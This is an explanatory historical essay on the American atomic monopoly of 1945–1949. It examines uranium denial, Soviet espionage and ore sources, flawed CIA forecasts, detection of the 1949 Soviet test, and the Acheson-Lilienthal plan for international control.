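# The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949, and whether the United States could have kept it

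## The American atomic monopoly and the ways it might have been kept

The American atomic monopoly was the period from July 1945 to August 1949 when only the United States had atomic bombs. It began with a test in the New Mexico desert in the last weeks of the Second World War and ended when the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb. While the United States held the monopoly, its wartime alliance with the Soviet Union collapsed and the Cold War began. American officials tried to slow the spread of the weapon through secrecy and uranium purchases, and they proposed an international authority to control it. They never attacked the Soviet Union or issued an ultimatum to make it stop its own program.

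In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester asks why the United States held back. Blackwell, reviewing the book in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, credits Quester with examining every hypothesis. How much the United States lost by holding back depends on whether threats, war or any other policy could have prolonged the monopoly, and for how long.

The United States did have a lead. On April 25, 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Harry Truman, who had been president for less than two weeks, that the country controlled the resources needed to build and use the bomb and that no other nation could reach this position for some years (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). Stimson also thought it "practically certain" that the United States could not keep this position indefinitely, because scientists in many countries already knew parts of the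 work and future methods would probably be cheaper and use more common materials. In the typescript, he named the Soviet Union as the only other country likely to be able to start production within a few years. Stimson published the memorandum without that clause in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947).

### Why the material was harder than the physics

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits an atom of uranium-235, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further atoms. An explosion needs a minimum quantity of material, called the critical mass, and the bomb has to bring it together very fast. In the 1940s, two materials could be used, uranium-235 and plutonium. These are called fissile materials, and both are hard to obtain.

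Two days before Truman's briefing, Groves, the Army general in charge of the Manhattan Project (the American bomb program), explained the difficulty of obtaining uranium-235 in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons instead of splitting. Even a perfect separation process would therefore need more than 140 kilograms of natural uranium for each kilogram of uranium-235.

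One way to get the material for a bomb is to separate the two kinds of uranium. They behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to exploit the slight difference in weight. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, they used three methods. They pumped uranium gas through long series of porous membranes, which the lighter atoms pass through more readily. They fired charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. They also held a liquid uranium compound between a hot and a cold surface in a vertical pipe, so that the lighter part gathered at the top. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, making enough uranium-235 for the only uranium bomb of the war took the output of all three plants.

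The other way is to make plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Workers at Hanford, in Washington State, loaded cylinders of natural uranium into an early nuclear reactor, a large block of graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons enough to keep a chain reaction going in the uranium-235, while some of the uranium-238 captured neutrons and turned into plutonium. After about three months the workers removed the cylinders and extracted the plutonium. Since plutonium is a different element from uranium, ordinary chemistry can separate the two. The hard part was designing the weapon, because plutonium would not work in the simple gun design that fired one piece of uranium into another. It needed a sphere of explosives to crush it inward.

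Most of the money went to the sites that produced the bomb's fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through the end of 1945 at about $1.89 billion, of which 63 percent went to Oak Ridge, 21 percent to Hanford and 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In April 1945 Groves counted some 79,000 construction workers and operators at Oak Ridge and about 6,100 employees at Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He argues that German physicists were not very far behind in their understanding, but that Germany never came close to turning it into an industrial program.

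The basic physics was barely a secret. Physicists all over the world knew about chain reactions and critical mass before Hiroshima. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government released a general account of the project, the *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945). As Wellerstein notes, the official accounts left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the large plants. A rival lacked this knowledge, as well as uranium ore and time.

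A second country could probably have built a bomb for less than the United States spent. Groves explained that the American project began three major plants at once because its leaders expected at least one method to fail, but none did. Planners who knew this could choose one method and build no backups.

### From the first test to the second bomb power

Most of the diplomatic dates below come from *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the early attempts to govern atomic energy.

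| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16, 1945 | The Manhattan Project explodes the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, in the Trinity test |
| August 6 and 9, 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| January 1946 | The United Nations General Assembly authorizes an Atomic Energy Commission to study international control |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan to the commission; the Soviet Union answers with a plan of its own |
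| August 1, 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act |
| December 1946 | Ten members vote for the American plan; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain, in effect a veto |
| June 1948 to May 1949 | The Soviet Union blockades the western sectors of Berlin |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

The Atomic Energy Act was the main domestic law governing the monopoly. In January 1947 it transferred the program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (not the United Nations commission of similar name). It also classed all information on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons as "restricted data", which was secret from the moment it existed, whoever had produced it, until the government released it. Congress toughened the secrecy clauses after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored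 the bill in the House, argued that the American advantage in weapons could only be temporary and that the country should aim to keep its lead in research.

The law also shut out allies. Britain had joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. The agreement also barred either country from using the bomb against a third country without the other's consent, so when the monopoly began, the United States needed British consent, on paper, to use its own weapon. Britain received no more weapons information after 1946. It built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

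### Denial, agreement, threat and war

Preventive control means any action by the holder of a weapon to stop others from acquiring it. The United States had four ways to do this in the 1940s, each with its own deadline.

Denial meant withholding what a bomb program needs, chiefly ore and engineering knowledge. Groves wanted to bring the world's available uranium and thorium under American and British control, and to continue research to hold the lead. Denial had to start early. In September 1944 the two governments signed their first ore agreement with Belgium, whose Congo colony had the richest known deposits. Groves reported that the Soviet government had been trying to get details of the project through its agents since early 1943, more than two years before the monopoly began.

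Agreement meant international control, which would have placed atomic energy under an international authority with power to inspect or own the plants. Unlike the other routes, it would have kept the bomb from the Soviet Union by ending the monopoly, because under the American proposals the United States would eventually have given up its own bombs too. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, raised the control of atomic bombs as a matter of relations with the Soviet Union on September 11, nine days after Japan's formal surrender. The vote of December 1946 effectively closed the subject. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the administration had already lost hope by the middle of that year and kept negotiating for propaganda, which would leave less than a year in which a bargain was possible on the American side.

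A threat would have been an ultimatum to stop the program and admit inspectors or face attack. The United States would have needed enough bombs to frighten the Soviet leadership, and it would have had to act before the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic bombs. These conditions conflicted, because the American stockpile was smallest in the years when the Soviet program was furthest from a bomb. A war would have had to begin in the same period and would have required more. American forces would have had to destroy the Soviet program, and then someone would have had to keep it from restarting indefinitely, because people would still have known the physics.

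A war to keep the monopoly would have been preventive rather than preemptive. A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be stronger later, and it makes a preemptive attack because it believes its enemy is about to attack. The political scientist Jack Levy describes preemptors as people who do not want war but feel that they have no choice, and who seek the advantage of moving first. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs before August 1949, so no Soviet atomic attack could have been imminent. An American strike against a Soviet army about to invade Western Europe would have been preemptive, but its purpose would have been to save Western Europe rather than to keep the monopoly.

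### How to judge a choice nobody made

Whether any of these routes would have worked is a counterfactual question, one about events that did not occur. Historians disagree about whether such questions are worth asking. E. H. Carr dismissed them as parlor games, too arbitrary and too easily bent to the historian's own views. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, replies that nearly every causal claim already contains a counterfactual, and offers rules for using counterfactuals rigorously.

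A claim that the United States could have kept its atomic monopoly should specify what would have been different, what would have resulted, and how the change would have led to that result. "Keeping the monopoly" could mean delaying the Soviet bomb from 1949 to 1952 or preventing any other state from ever getting one, and a policy might easily achieve the delay without achieving permanent prevention.

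The change should also be as small as possible. A different decision by a president is a small change, especially if he came close to making it. A Soviet Union without uranium, or an American public eager for another world war in 1946, is a large change that would have altered too much else for anyone to trace the results. Levy cites the historian Niall Ferguson's stricter test, which allows only alternatives that contemporaries can be shown to have considered. Denial and agreement easily pass this test, since Stimson described both to President Roosevelt in March 1945, as "secret close-in attempted control" by the project's existing owners and as international control based on freedom of science and access. The historian Paul Schroeder would also allow options that contemporaries failed to see.

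Levy separates the plausibility of a choice from the plausibility of its supposed result. Truman might have been very unlikely to send Stalin an ultimatum that would have worked, or likely to send one that would have failed. Long chains of events deserve particular suspicion because the probabilities of their steps multiply. If a plan has four steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the plan has about a 24 percent chance of success. The adversary can also respond in ways that push history back toward its original course. For example, Soviet engineers could have replaced bombed plants with new ones underground.

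Hindsight causes a different kind of error, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more likely than it looked at the time. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came four years and one month after Trinity, yet Zaidi and Dafoe recount that it surprised most American intelligence and military planners. What the United States could have done in 1947 is therefore a separate question from what Truman could reasonably have decided then, without knowing that about two years remained.

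Even with good rules, the answers remain uncertain. The historian Francis Gavin, in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, calls explaining why something did not happen "a methodological nightmare". He is writing about thermonuclear war, whose absence has several credible explanations besides deterrence. The absence of a preventive war poses the same problem, because a shortage of bombs, moral revulsion and a belief that there was plenty of time would each have produced the same restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how officials formed beliefs and made decisions, and putting less weight on the outcome.

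Schroeder's method starts from a different outcome and works backward to what would have had to be true for it to occur. This suits the problem better than changing one decision and guessing what would have followed. Applied to the monopoly, it means working out how much ore, how much warning, how many bombs and how many years of occupation each route required, and comparing the answers with what the United States had. Many of those quantities are on record, but Stalin's probable response to an ultimatum is not, and Zaidi and Dafoe found the historical work on the Soviet side comparatively limited.

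## Whether secrecy and uranium purchases could delay a Soviet bomb

The United States first tried to deny the Soviet Union the means to build a bomb, which it could start doing during the war and without Soviet consent. In June 1944 the American and British governments created the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy uranium and thorium abroad. Thorium mattered because a reactor can turn it into a material that also sustains a chain reaction. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, Groves had paid $37.5 million into the Trust's special account by 1947, outside the usual auditing. In 1944 the Trust bought about 1,560 metric tons of uranium oxide ore from the Belgian Congo.

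By the end of 1945 the Trust seemed to have cornered the market. On December 3, Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, told Secretary of War Robert Patterson that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 percent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. The group's share was smaller for deposits not yet in production. Of the large lower-grade deposits that could soon be mined, South Africa, then in the British Empire, had 60 percent and Sweden the rest. Of the poor deposits that might open in ten years or more, regardless of cost, the group had only 35 percent, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. Groves considered Soviet ore "far inferior" and probably out of reach "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

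Poor ore makes uranium more expensive to produce, but it does not make a bomb impossible. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) defines high-grade ore as at least 50 percent uranium and reports that Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. At those grades, Soviet miners had to dig 50 to 100 tons of ore for each ton of uranium, compared with two tons of high-grade ore, and extracting the uranium took more labor, chemicals and time. In his letter, Groves put the minimum working stock for an atomic project at about 100 tons of uranium and thorium, and ruled out complete control of the world's supply. A government that needed so little and disregarded cost could build its first bombs from deposits that the Trust had not thought worth buying.

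The Allies also tried to keep German uranium and expertise out of Soviet hands. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a history for the CIA's journal, says they interned ten leading German nuclear scientists near London and removed people and materials from areas the Soviet Union was about to occupy. They also bombed the Auer company's plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, which had made uranium metal for the German program. From April 1946, according to Steury, export controls covered any equipment that might help produce uranium. Lowenhaupt recounts that a Soviet purchasing team in New York still bought about $3 million of goods, apparently for the atomic program, including a complete set of machinery for extracting radium from uranium ore wastes.

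### Where the Soviet uranium came from

At the end of the war, the Soviet Union was as short of uranium as Groves believed. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) explains that almost all known Soviet deposits lay in and around the Fergana Valley in Central Asia, and that extracting uranium from these scattered, low-grade ores cost about ten times as much as extracting any other metal. Soviet scientists had 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940. In 1943 and 1944 the government reopened an old mine in what is now Tajikistan and searched widely for new deposits, without success. It then gave the mines to the secret police, the NKVD, which used prisoners to work them. In spring 1945 the NKVD counted 430 tons of available ore, which contained very little uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, reported only seven tons of uranium oxide on hand in May, according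 to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000).

Kurchatov needed far more uranium than that. The first Soviet research reactor, F-1, took 46 tons. The first reactor for producing plutonium, built in the Urals in 1948, took another 150 tons.

The Soviet Union's first large supply of uranium came from Germany. In May 1945 Soviet physicists dressed as NKVD colonels followed the Red Army into Berlin, looking for scientists, equipment and uranium. At Oranienburg, which had been bombed, a search team found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide. Two of the physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned from a factory's records that a company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium elsewhere. A manager of the company spent a night with Soviet counterintelligence and then revealed that the uranium was in Neustadt, a name shared by ten towns in the Soviet zone.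 In the last one they visited, the physicists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels in a tannery warehouse.

In 1946 Kurchatov put the total amount of uranium oxide and other compounds taken from Germany at 300 tons. If all of it is counted as oxide, it contained about 250 tons of uranium, more than enough to load both reactors. Khariton recalled that Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the project a year.

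Czechoslovakia was the next source. The mines at Jáchymov, near the German border, had supplied the Curies with ore, and the Red Army occupied them in August 1945. On November 23 the Czechoslovak government signed a secret treaty that made the Soviet Union the only buyer of its uranium. Zeman, in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb*, notes that the terms closely resembled those of the Trust's agreement with Belgium and suggests that Soviet officials, who had good intelligence on the Manhattan Project, may have copied that agreement. Groves sent Patterson the 97 percent figure ten days after the signing. By 1948 Jáchymov had almost 8,000 workers, nearly half of them German prisoners of war.

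The same mountains continue into Saxony, in what was then the Soviet zone of Germany. In August 1945 nobody knew that the Saxon side held the richest uranium deposits in Europe. By July 1949, a State Department note on the latest intelligence estimate put Soviet supplies at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, including 250 to 400 tons from Saxony and 200 to 250 from Czechoslovakia. Subtracting all foreign supplies leaves only 100 to 150 tons from Soviet mines. According to the note, the Saxon deposits would run out in about a year, but East Germany went on mining uranium for decades. *Uranium production in Eastern Europe and its environmental impact*, a survey of the published literature, finds that Eastern Europe produced about two-thirds of all Soviet uranium.

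The Trust could buy ore only from countries that were free to sell it. About four-fifths of the Soviet supply in 1949 came from countries the Soviet Union controlled, mainly because its army had reached them first.

### What the spies and the Smyth Report gave away

Secrecy failed earlier than the ore purchases did. Kurchatov began work in late 1942 by reading more than 200 intelligence reports, which Oleynikov describes as covering almost every aspect of the American program. The most damaging leaks came later, from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 in 1944, both passed on the principle of the plutonium bomb, and Fuchs also described the design in detail. Correll (2015) calls the first Soviet bomb an exact copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Loeber (2002), in *Building the Bombs*, adds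 two spies whom investigators never identified. One described part of the gaseous diffusion process (the porous-membrane method), and the other supplied the layout of a plant at Oak Ridge.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union differ. Burr (2009), citing the historian David Holloway, puts it at a year or two. Loeber reports a general belief that the thefts from Los Alamos saved three to five years, but cautions that nobody knows for sure.

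The lower figure is easier to defend. A bomb needs both a design and plutonium, and Soviet designers could work while others built the reactor. The production reactor was not ready until 1948, so the designers had nearly three years after Hiroshima before their work could have delayed the bomb. Los Alamos tested a plutonium bomb a little over two years after it opened. If Soviet physicists working alone from August 1945 had taken twice as long, they would have been ready in early 1950, only about six months after the actual test. For a delay of two years, they would have had to take more than two and a half times as long as Los Alamos. The stolen information could have saved more time only if it also prevented serious mistakes in building the plants.

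The *Smyth Report* described which methods had worked but left out the engineering details needed to copy them. A Moscow publisher issued a Russian translation in 1946. Gudin, writing about a physics institute in the Urals that joined the Soviet project, quotes the passage that praises the gaseous diffusion group for its courage and persistence. A Soviet engineer could conclude from this passage that the method was extremely difficult but had worked. Neither Burr nor Loeber separately estimates how much time the report saved. It probably saved months at most, because Kurchatov already had better information from spies. The report would have been more useful to a country without such intelligence.

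The most useful information was that a bomb could be built at all, and the United States revealed that by bombing Hiroshima. In June 1945 the Soviet program was so unhurried that its managers took the newly arrived German scientists to the Bolshoi ballet. On August 20, two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet government created by decree a special committee and a new directorate to run a crash program.

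Better security could have stopped some of the spies. Loeber blames hasty background checks, the automatic acceptance of British clearances, looser travel rules at Los Alamos from September 1944, and weekly meetings at which scientists discussed every part of the bomb. The meetings were meant to speed up the work, so ending them might have delayed the American bomb too. All these precautions would have had to be taken during the war, because the Soviet Union already had the design by the time the monopoly began.

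### When Americans expected a Soviet bomb

American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb differed by more than a decade. Groves's was among the longest, at about 20 years. In 1948 he still wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, technical skill and number of scientists to come close to duplicating the Manhattan Project (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust*, 2014). Correll gives the armed services' forecasts. The others below come from Steury and Burr, and most are by the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became the CIA's analytical branch in 1947.

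| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | 1945 | About 20 years away |
| Navy | Late 1940s | 1965 |
| Army | Late 1940s | 1960 |
| Air Force | Late 1940s | By 1952 |
| Office of Reports and Estimates | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Office of Reports and Estimates | June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| Office of Reports and Estimates | December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
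| British Joint Intelligence Committee | Late 1940s | January 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably |
| Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee | July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably |

The CIA's forecasts got worse as its analysts did more work. On August 24, 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, they repeated that 1953 was the "most probable" date for a Soviet bomb. They gave the same date on September 20, three weeks after the test. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. This was roughly true of its earliest possible date, but its "most probable" date was almost four years late.

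The main mistake was to trust prewar geological surveys over much better evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun producing very pure calcium, which engineers use to turn uranium oxide into metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons of calcium a month, enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. In July 1947 a source obtained shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were making uranium metal for the Soviet program.

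In a June 1947 report, the analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviet Union was building two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded that it did not have the ore to run them. They estimated that it had 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. But 514 tons of oxide contains more than 430 tons of uranium, over twice what the first two Soviet reactors required. Even if the surveys had been right, a shortage of ore would have limited how many bombs the Soviet Union could make but would not have prevented the first one.

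The same report based its January 1950 date on the American timetable. It assumed that the Soviet Union had, at best, just started a small reactor like the one the Manhattan Project first ran in December 1942. The Americans had needed about 31 months to get from that point to the Trinity test, and adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950. Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide, because Soviet scientists could use stolen and published information and knew that a bomb would work. Yet the interval was about right, and the error was in the starting date. The Soviet reactor, F-1, had started on December 25, 1946, and the American interval counted from that day ends in the second week of August 1949, about three weeks before the Soviet test.

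American analysts were also watching for the wrong kind of reactor. A reactor can slow its neutrons with either graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen), and American intelligence had good evidence of a large Soviet heavy-water program. According to the calculations in the State Department note, heavy-water reactors alone could not yield enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The note also cited "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. But Kurchatov had chosen graphite because it was faster, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

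Soviet security explains part of the intelligence failure. It hid the program's schedule and also its plants, which would have mattered to anyone planning to bomb them. But the CIA also put little effort into the problem. Steury counts about 80 estimates that its Office of Reports and Estimates wrote between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet atomic program. The agency's forecasts gave American officials little reason to hurry.

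### How the Air Force detected the 1949 test

The United States detected the Soviet bomb by sampling the air. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army chief of staff, assigned the Army Air Forces to detect foreign atomic explosions. By spring 1949 weather planes routinely carried paper filters to catch radioactive dust downwind of the Soviet Union. This interim network was running well before analysts expected a Soviet test.

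The Soviet Union tested its bomb on August 29, 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. On September 3 a WB-29, a weather version of the B-29 bomber, collected radioactive material on its filters while flying from Japan to Alaska. This set off the detection system's 112th alert. The first 111 had all had natural causes, such as earthquakes. Later flights collected more samples, and British aircraft picked up traces north of Scotland. The Navy found fission products in rainwater that it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington.

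Laboratories then had to show that the dust came from a bomb. Splitting uranium or plutonium creates many radioactive substances that decay at different rates, so chemists can separate them and calculate when each one formed. A reactor produces them over weeks or months, whereas a bomb creates them all at once. The substances in the samples had all formed at the same time, in the last days of August. The debris also showed that the bomb had a plutonium core surrounded by natural uranium. Truman announced the explosion on September 23. Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned Stalin, who had wanted to keep the test secret and did not know that the Americans could detect one.

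The system worked very well, but it could only detect an explosion, so it could not warn the United States before the monopoly ended or show in 1947 or 1948 whether denial was working.

### How much longer stricter denial could have held

By the end of August 1945, withholding materials and information could no longer delay a Soviet bomb by much. The Soviet Union had the German uranium oxide, the Jáchymov mines and the design of the plutonium bomb, and it knew that the bomb worked. Truman could have suppressed the *Smyth Report*, which came out that month, and closed the gaps in export controls, but these measures would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb by only a few months.

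The Allies could have delayed the Soviet bomb longer by keeping more German uranium out of Soviet hands in the last year of the war. Kurchatov's estimate suggests that removing the uranium at Oranienburg and Neustadt, as the Allies did with other German stocks, would have caused a delay of a year. The delay probably would not have been much longer, because uranium from Czechoslovakia and Saxony would soon have made up the loss.

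Losing those mines as well would have affected the later stockpile much more than the first bomb. If production inside the Soviet Union had risen steadily from almost nothing in mid-1945 to the 100 to 150 tons of oxide a year that American intelligence estimated for mid-1949, the Soviet Union would have had enough uranium to fill both reactors between the end of 1948 and the end of 1949, roughly a year later than it actually did. With losses in processing, the delay might have been two years. But keeping the Soviet Union out of Saxony and Jáchymov would have meant contesting land that the Red Army held, which goes well beyond denial.

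Catching Fuchs and Hall in time might have delayed the Soviet bomb by the year or two that Burr reports. The delays would have overlapped, since a late reactor would also have given Soviet designers more time to work without stolen plans. Much stricter wartime denial could therefore plausibly have delayed the first Soviet test by one to three years, to between 1950 and 1952. Loeber's highest figure for espionage would extend the range to about five years. This policy could not have prevented a Soviet bomb permanently, because the Soviet Union had its own physicists, some ore of its own and a government willing to do whatever was needed to mine it.

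## How the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have detected a secret bomb program

Denial could have delayed a Soviet bomb by a few years. International control was meant to be more lasting, by giving every government a way to know that no other government was building a bomb. The idea predated the bomb itself. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his worries about an arms race to the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. Bohr wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the weapon was ready, while the news could still build trust, but they decided to keep the project secret.

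In September 1944 Bush and Conant proposed to Stimson that countries exchange all their scientific information on atomic bombs after the war. An international office would manage the exchange, and its staff would have free access to laboratories and military sites everywhere. In June 1945 seven Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, best known for opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They also suggested rationing uranium ore or keeping exact accounts of every pound mined. None of these proposals explained in detail how to catch a government that cheated.

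In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes gave that problem to a committee under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. After about seven weeks of work, they presented their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants followed Oppenheimer's lead in making an international authority the centerpiece of the plan, according to OSTI's *international control*, an Energy Department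 history.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection

The consultants first tried to make inspection work. Under the simplest treaty, governments would promise not to build bombs but would keep their own mines, enrichment plants and reactors, which foreign inspectors would check. But peaceful and military programs use the same plants for most of the steps. A reactor that produces power from natural uranium also produces plutonium. Such a reactor would be legal, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended to do with the plutonium.

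Inspection would take many people. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding against theft at a single gaseous diffusion plant would require 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, technicians and probably students were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able scientists would take the job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads.

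Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the people they were inspecting, and could not recognize a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants noted that enrichment plants were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but that no law of nature required this. Within about a decade, engineers in the Soviet Union had developed the gas centrifuge, which needs far less electricity and can fit in an ordinary industrial building.

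Their last objection was political. If every major country owned plants it could convert to making bombs, each would suspect the others and so have a reason to start a secret program.

Later experience partly supports the consultants. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants that governments own, and Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls it a weaker version of the authority proposed in 1946. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq secretly built enrichment plants elsewhere. The inspectors discovered those plants only after the Gulf War of 1991. But they had missed them because they had no access to undeclared sites, and international ownership of the declared sites would not have given them that access.

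### Making the activity itself the violation

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Any government that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the agreement, whatever it said the uranium was for. The consultants called this a "red light". Inspectors could establish a violation by finding the mine, without having to prove intent.

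The plan classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, either as it stood or after small alterations. These problems were getting the raw material, turning it into fissile material, and making that into a weapon. All other activities could stay in national or private hands.

| Activity | Who would run it |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The authority |
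| Enriching uranium | The authority |
| Running plutonium reactors and the plants that extract the plutonium | The authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The authority |
| Power reactors with fuel treated to make it hard to use in bombs | Governments or companies, under license and some supervision |
| Small research reactors with the same kind of fuel | Governments or companies, under license |
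| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Anyone |

The authority would also have done its own research, including on bombs, so that it would learn of new methods before anyone could exploit them. It could have made its operations easy to check from the start, for example by leaving a deposit unmined if the output would be hard to audit. It would also have become a large producer of power, since the consultants expected its reactors to generate about half of all atomic electricity.

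The plan depended on controlling uranium. The consultants argued that no other natural material could sustain a chain reaction, and that thorium was useful only to someone who already had a fair amount of uranium. Both claims have held up well. They also thought nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did so in a weapon within seven years. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need an atomic bomb to set them off.

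Their geology was less reliable. They believed that rich deposits occurred only under very special conditions, which would limit the area to survey. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, points out that prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946. The deposits in Saxony also proved far larger after the war than anyone had expected. According to Summerscales, uranium was so plentiful by the 1950s that controlling the mines was no longer workable.

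International ownership of mines also met resistance within the American government. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposals to the United Nations. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's team, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources of uranium. Another adviser, John Hancock, objected that countries would not give up mines that produced uranium only as a by-product of something more valuable. Baruch therefore asked for "dominion" over uranium in the ground instead of ownership, and in December 1946 the United Nations commission agreed that the authority need not own the mines.

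Letting governments mine uranium under license weakened the design, because a uranium mine would no longer be proof of a violation. Inspectors would have to find out whether some of the ore was going missing, the kind of checking the consultants had tried to avoid.

### Why denaturing gave less protection than the report implied

Leaving power reactors in national hands was safe only if their fuel was useless for bombs. The consultants proposed to "denature" the fuel by mixing in another form of the same element. As with natural uranium, separating the two forms would take a plant like those at Oak Ridge, though a smaller one. They wrote that no known method could make denatured material into an effective explosive without separating it. They estimated that a government taking the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

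Some readers concluded that denaturing had solved the problem, and Groves called a meeting of Manhattan Project scientists to correct this. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer, signed a statement that appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that building the separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed, it would take only some months. They warned against relying on denaturing for even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, but the control authority would need denaturing most when it lacked that assurance.

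The scientists also admitted that in some cases denaturing would make a bomb less powerful without preventing it. They could not give details for security reasons, but the physics is now public. The obvious way to denature uranium-235 is to dilute it with uranium-238, and uranium that is dilute enough cannot explode. In a running reactor, however, some of the uranium-238 gradually turns into plutonium, which is another bomb material. Plutonium is harder to denature. The usual contaminant is plutonium-240, which releases stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from this lower-grade plutonium.

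### How much warning a seizure would give

The authority's plants would have to stand on some country's territory, and that country could seize them. The consultants did not think the authority could defend them, because a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". They proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would still have plants on theirs and could respond in kind. The authority would also keep its stocks of bomb-grade material small.

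Warning time is the interval between discovering that a state has broken an agreement and that state having a usable bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the consultants estimated that a government would need "a year or more" after a seizure to produce enough bombs to influence a war. They gave no calculation, but a rough one is possible. A reactor of this type makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. The Hanford reactors had a design power of 250 megawatts, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium:

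6,000 grams ÷ 250 grams a day = 24 days for each bomb

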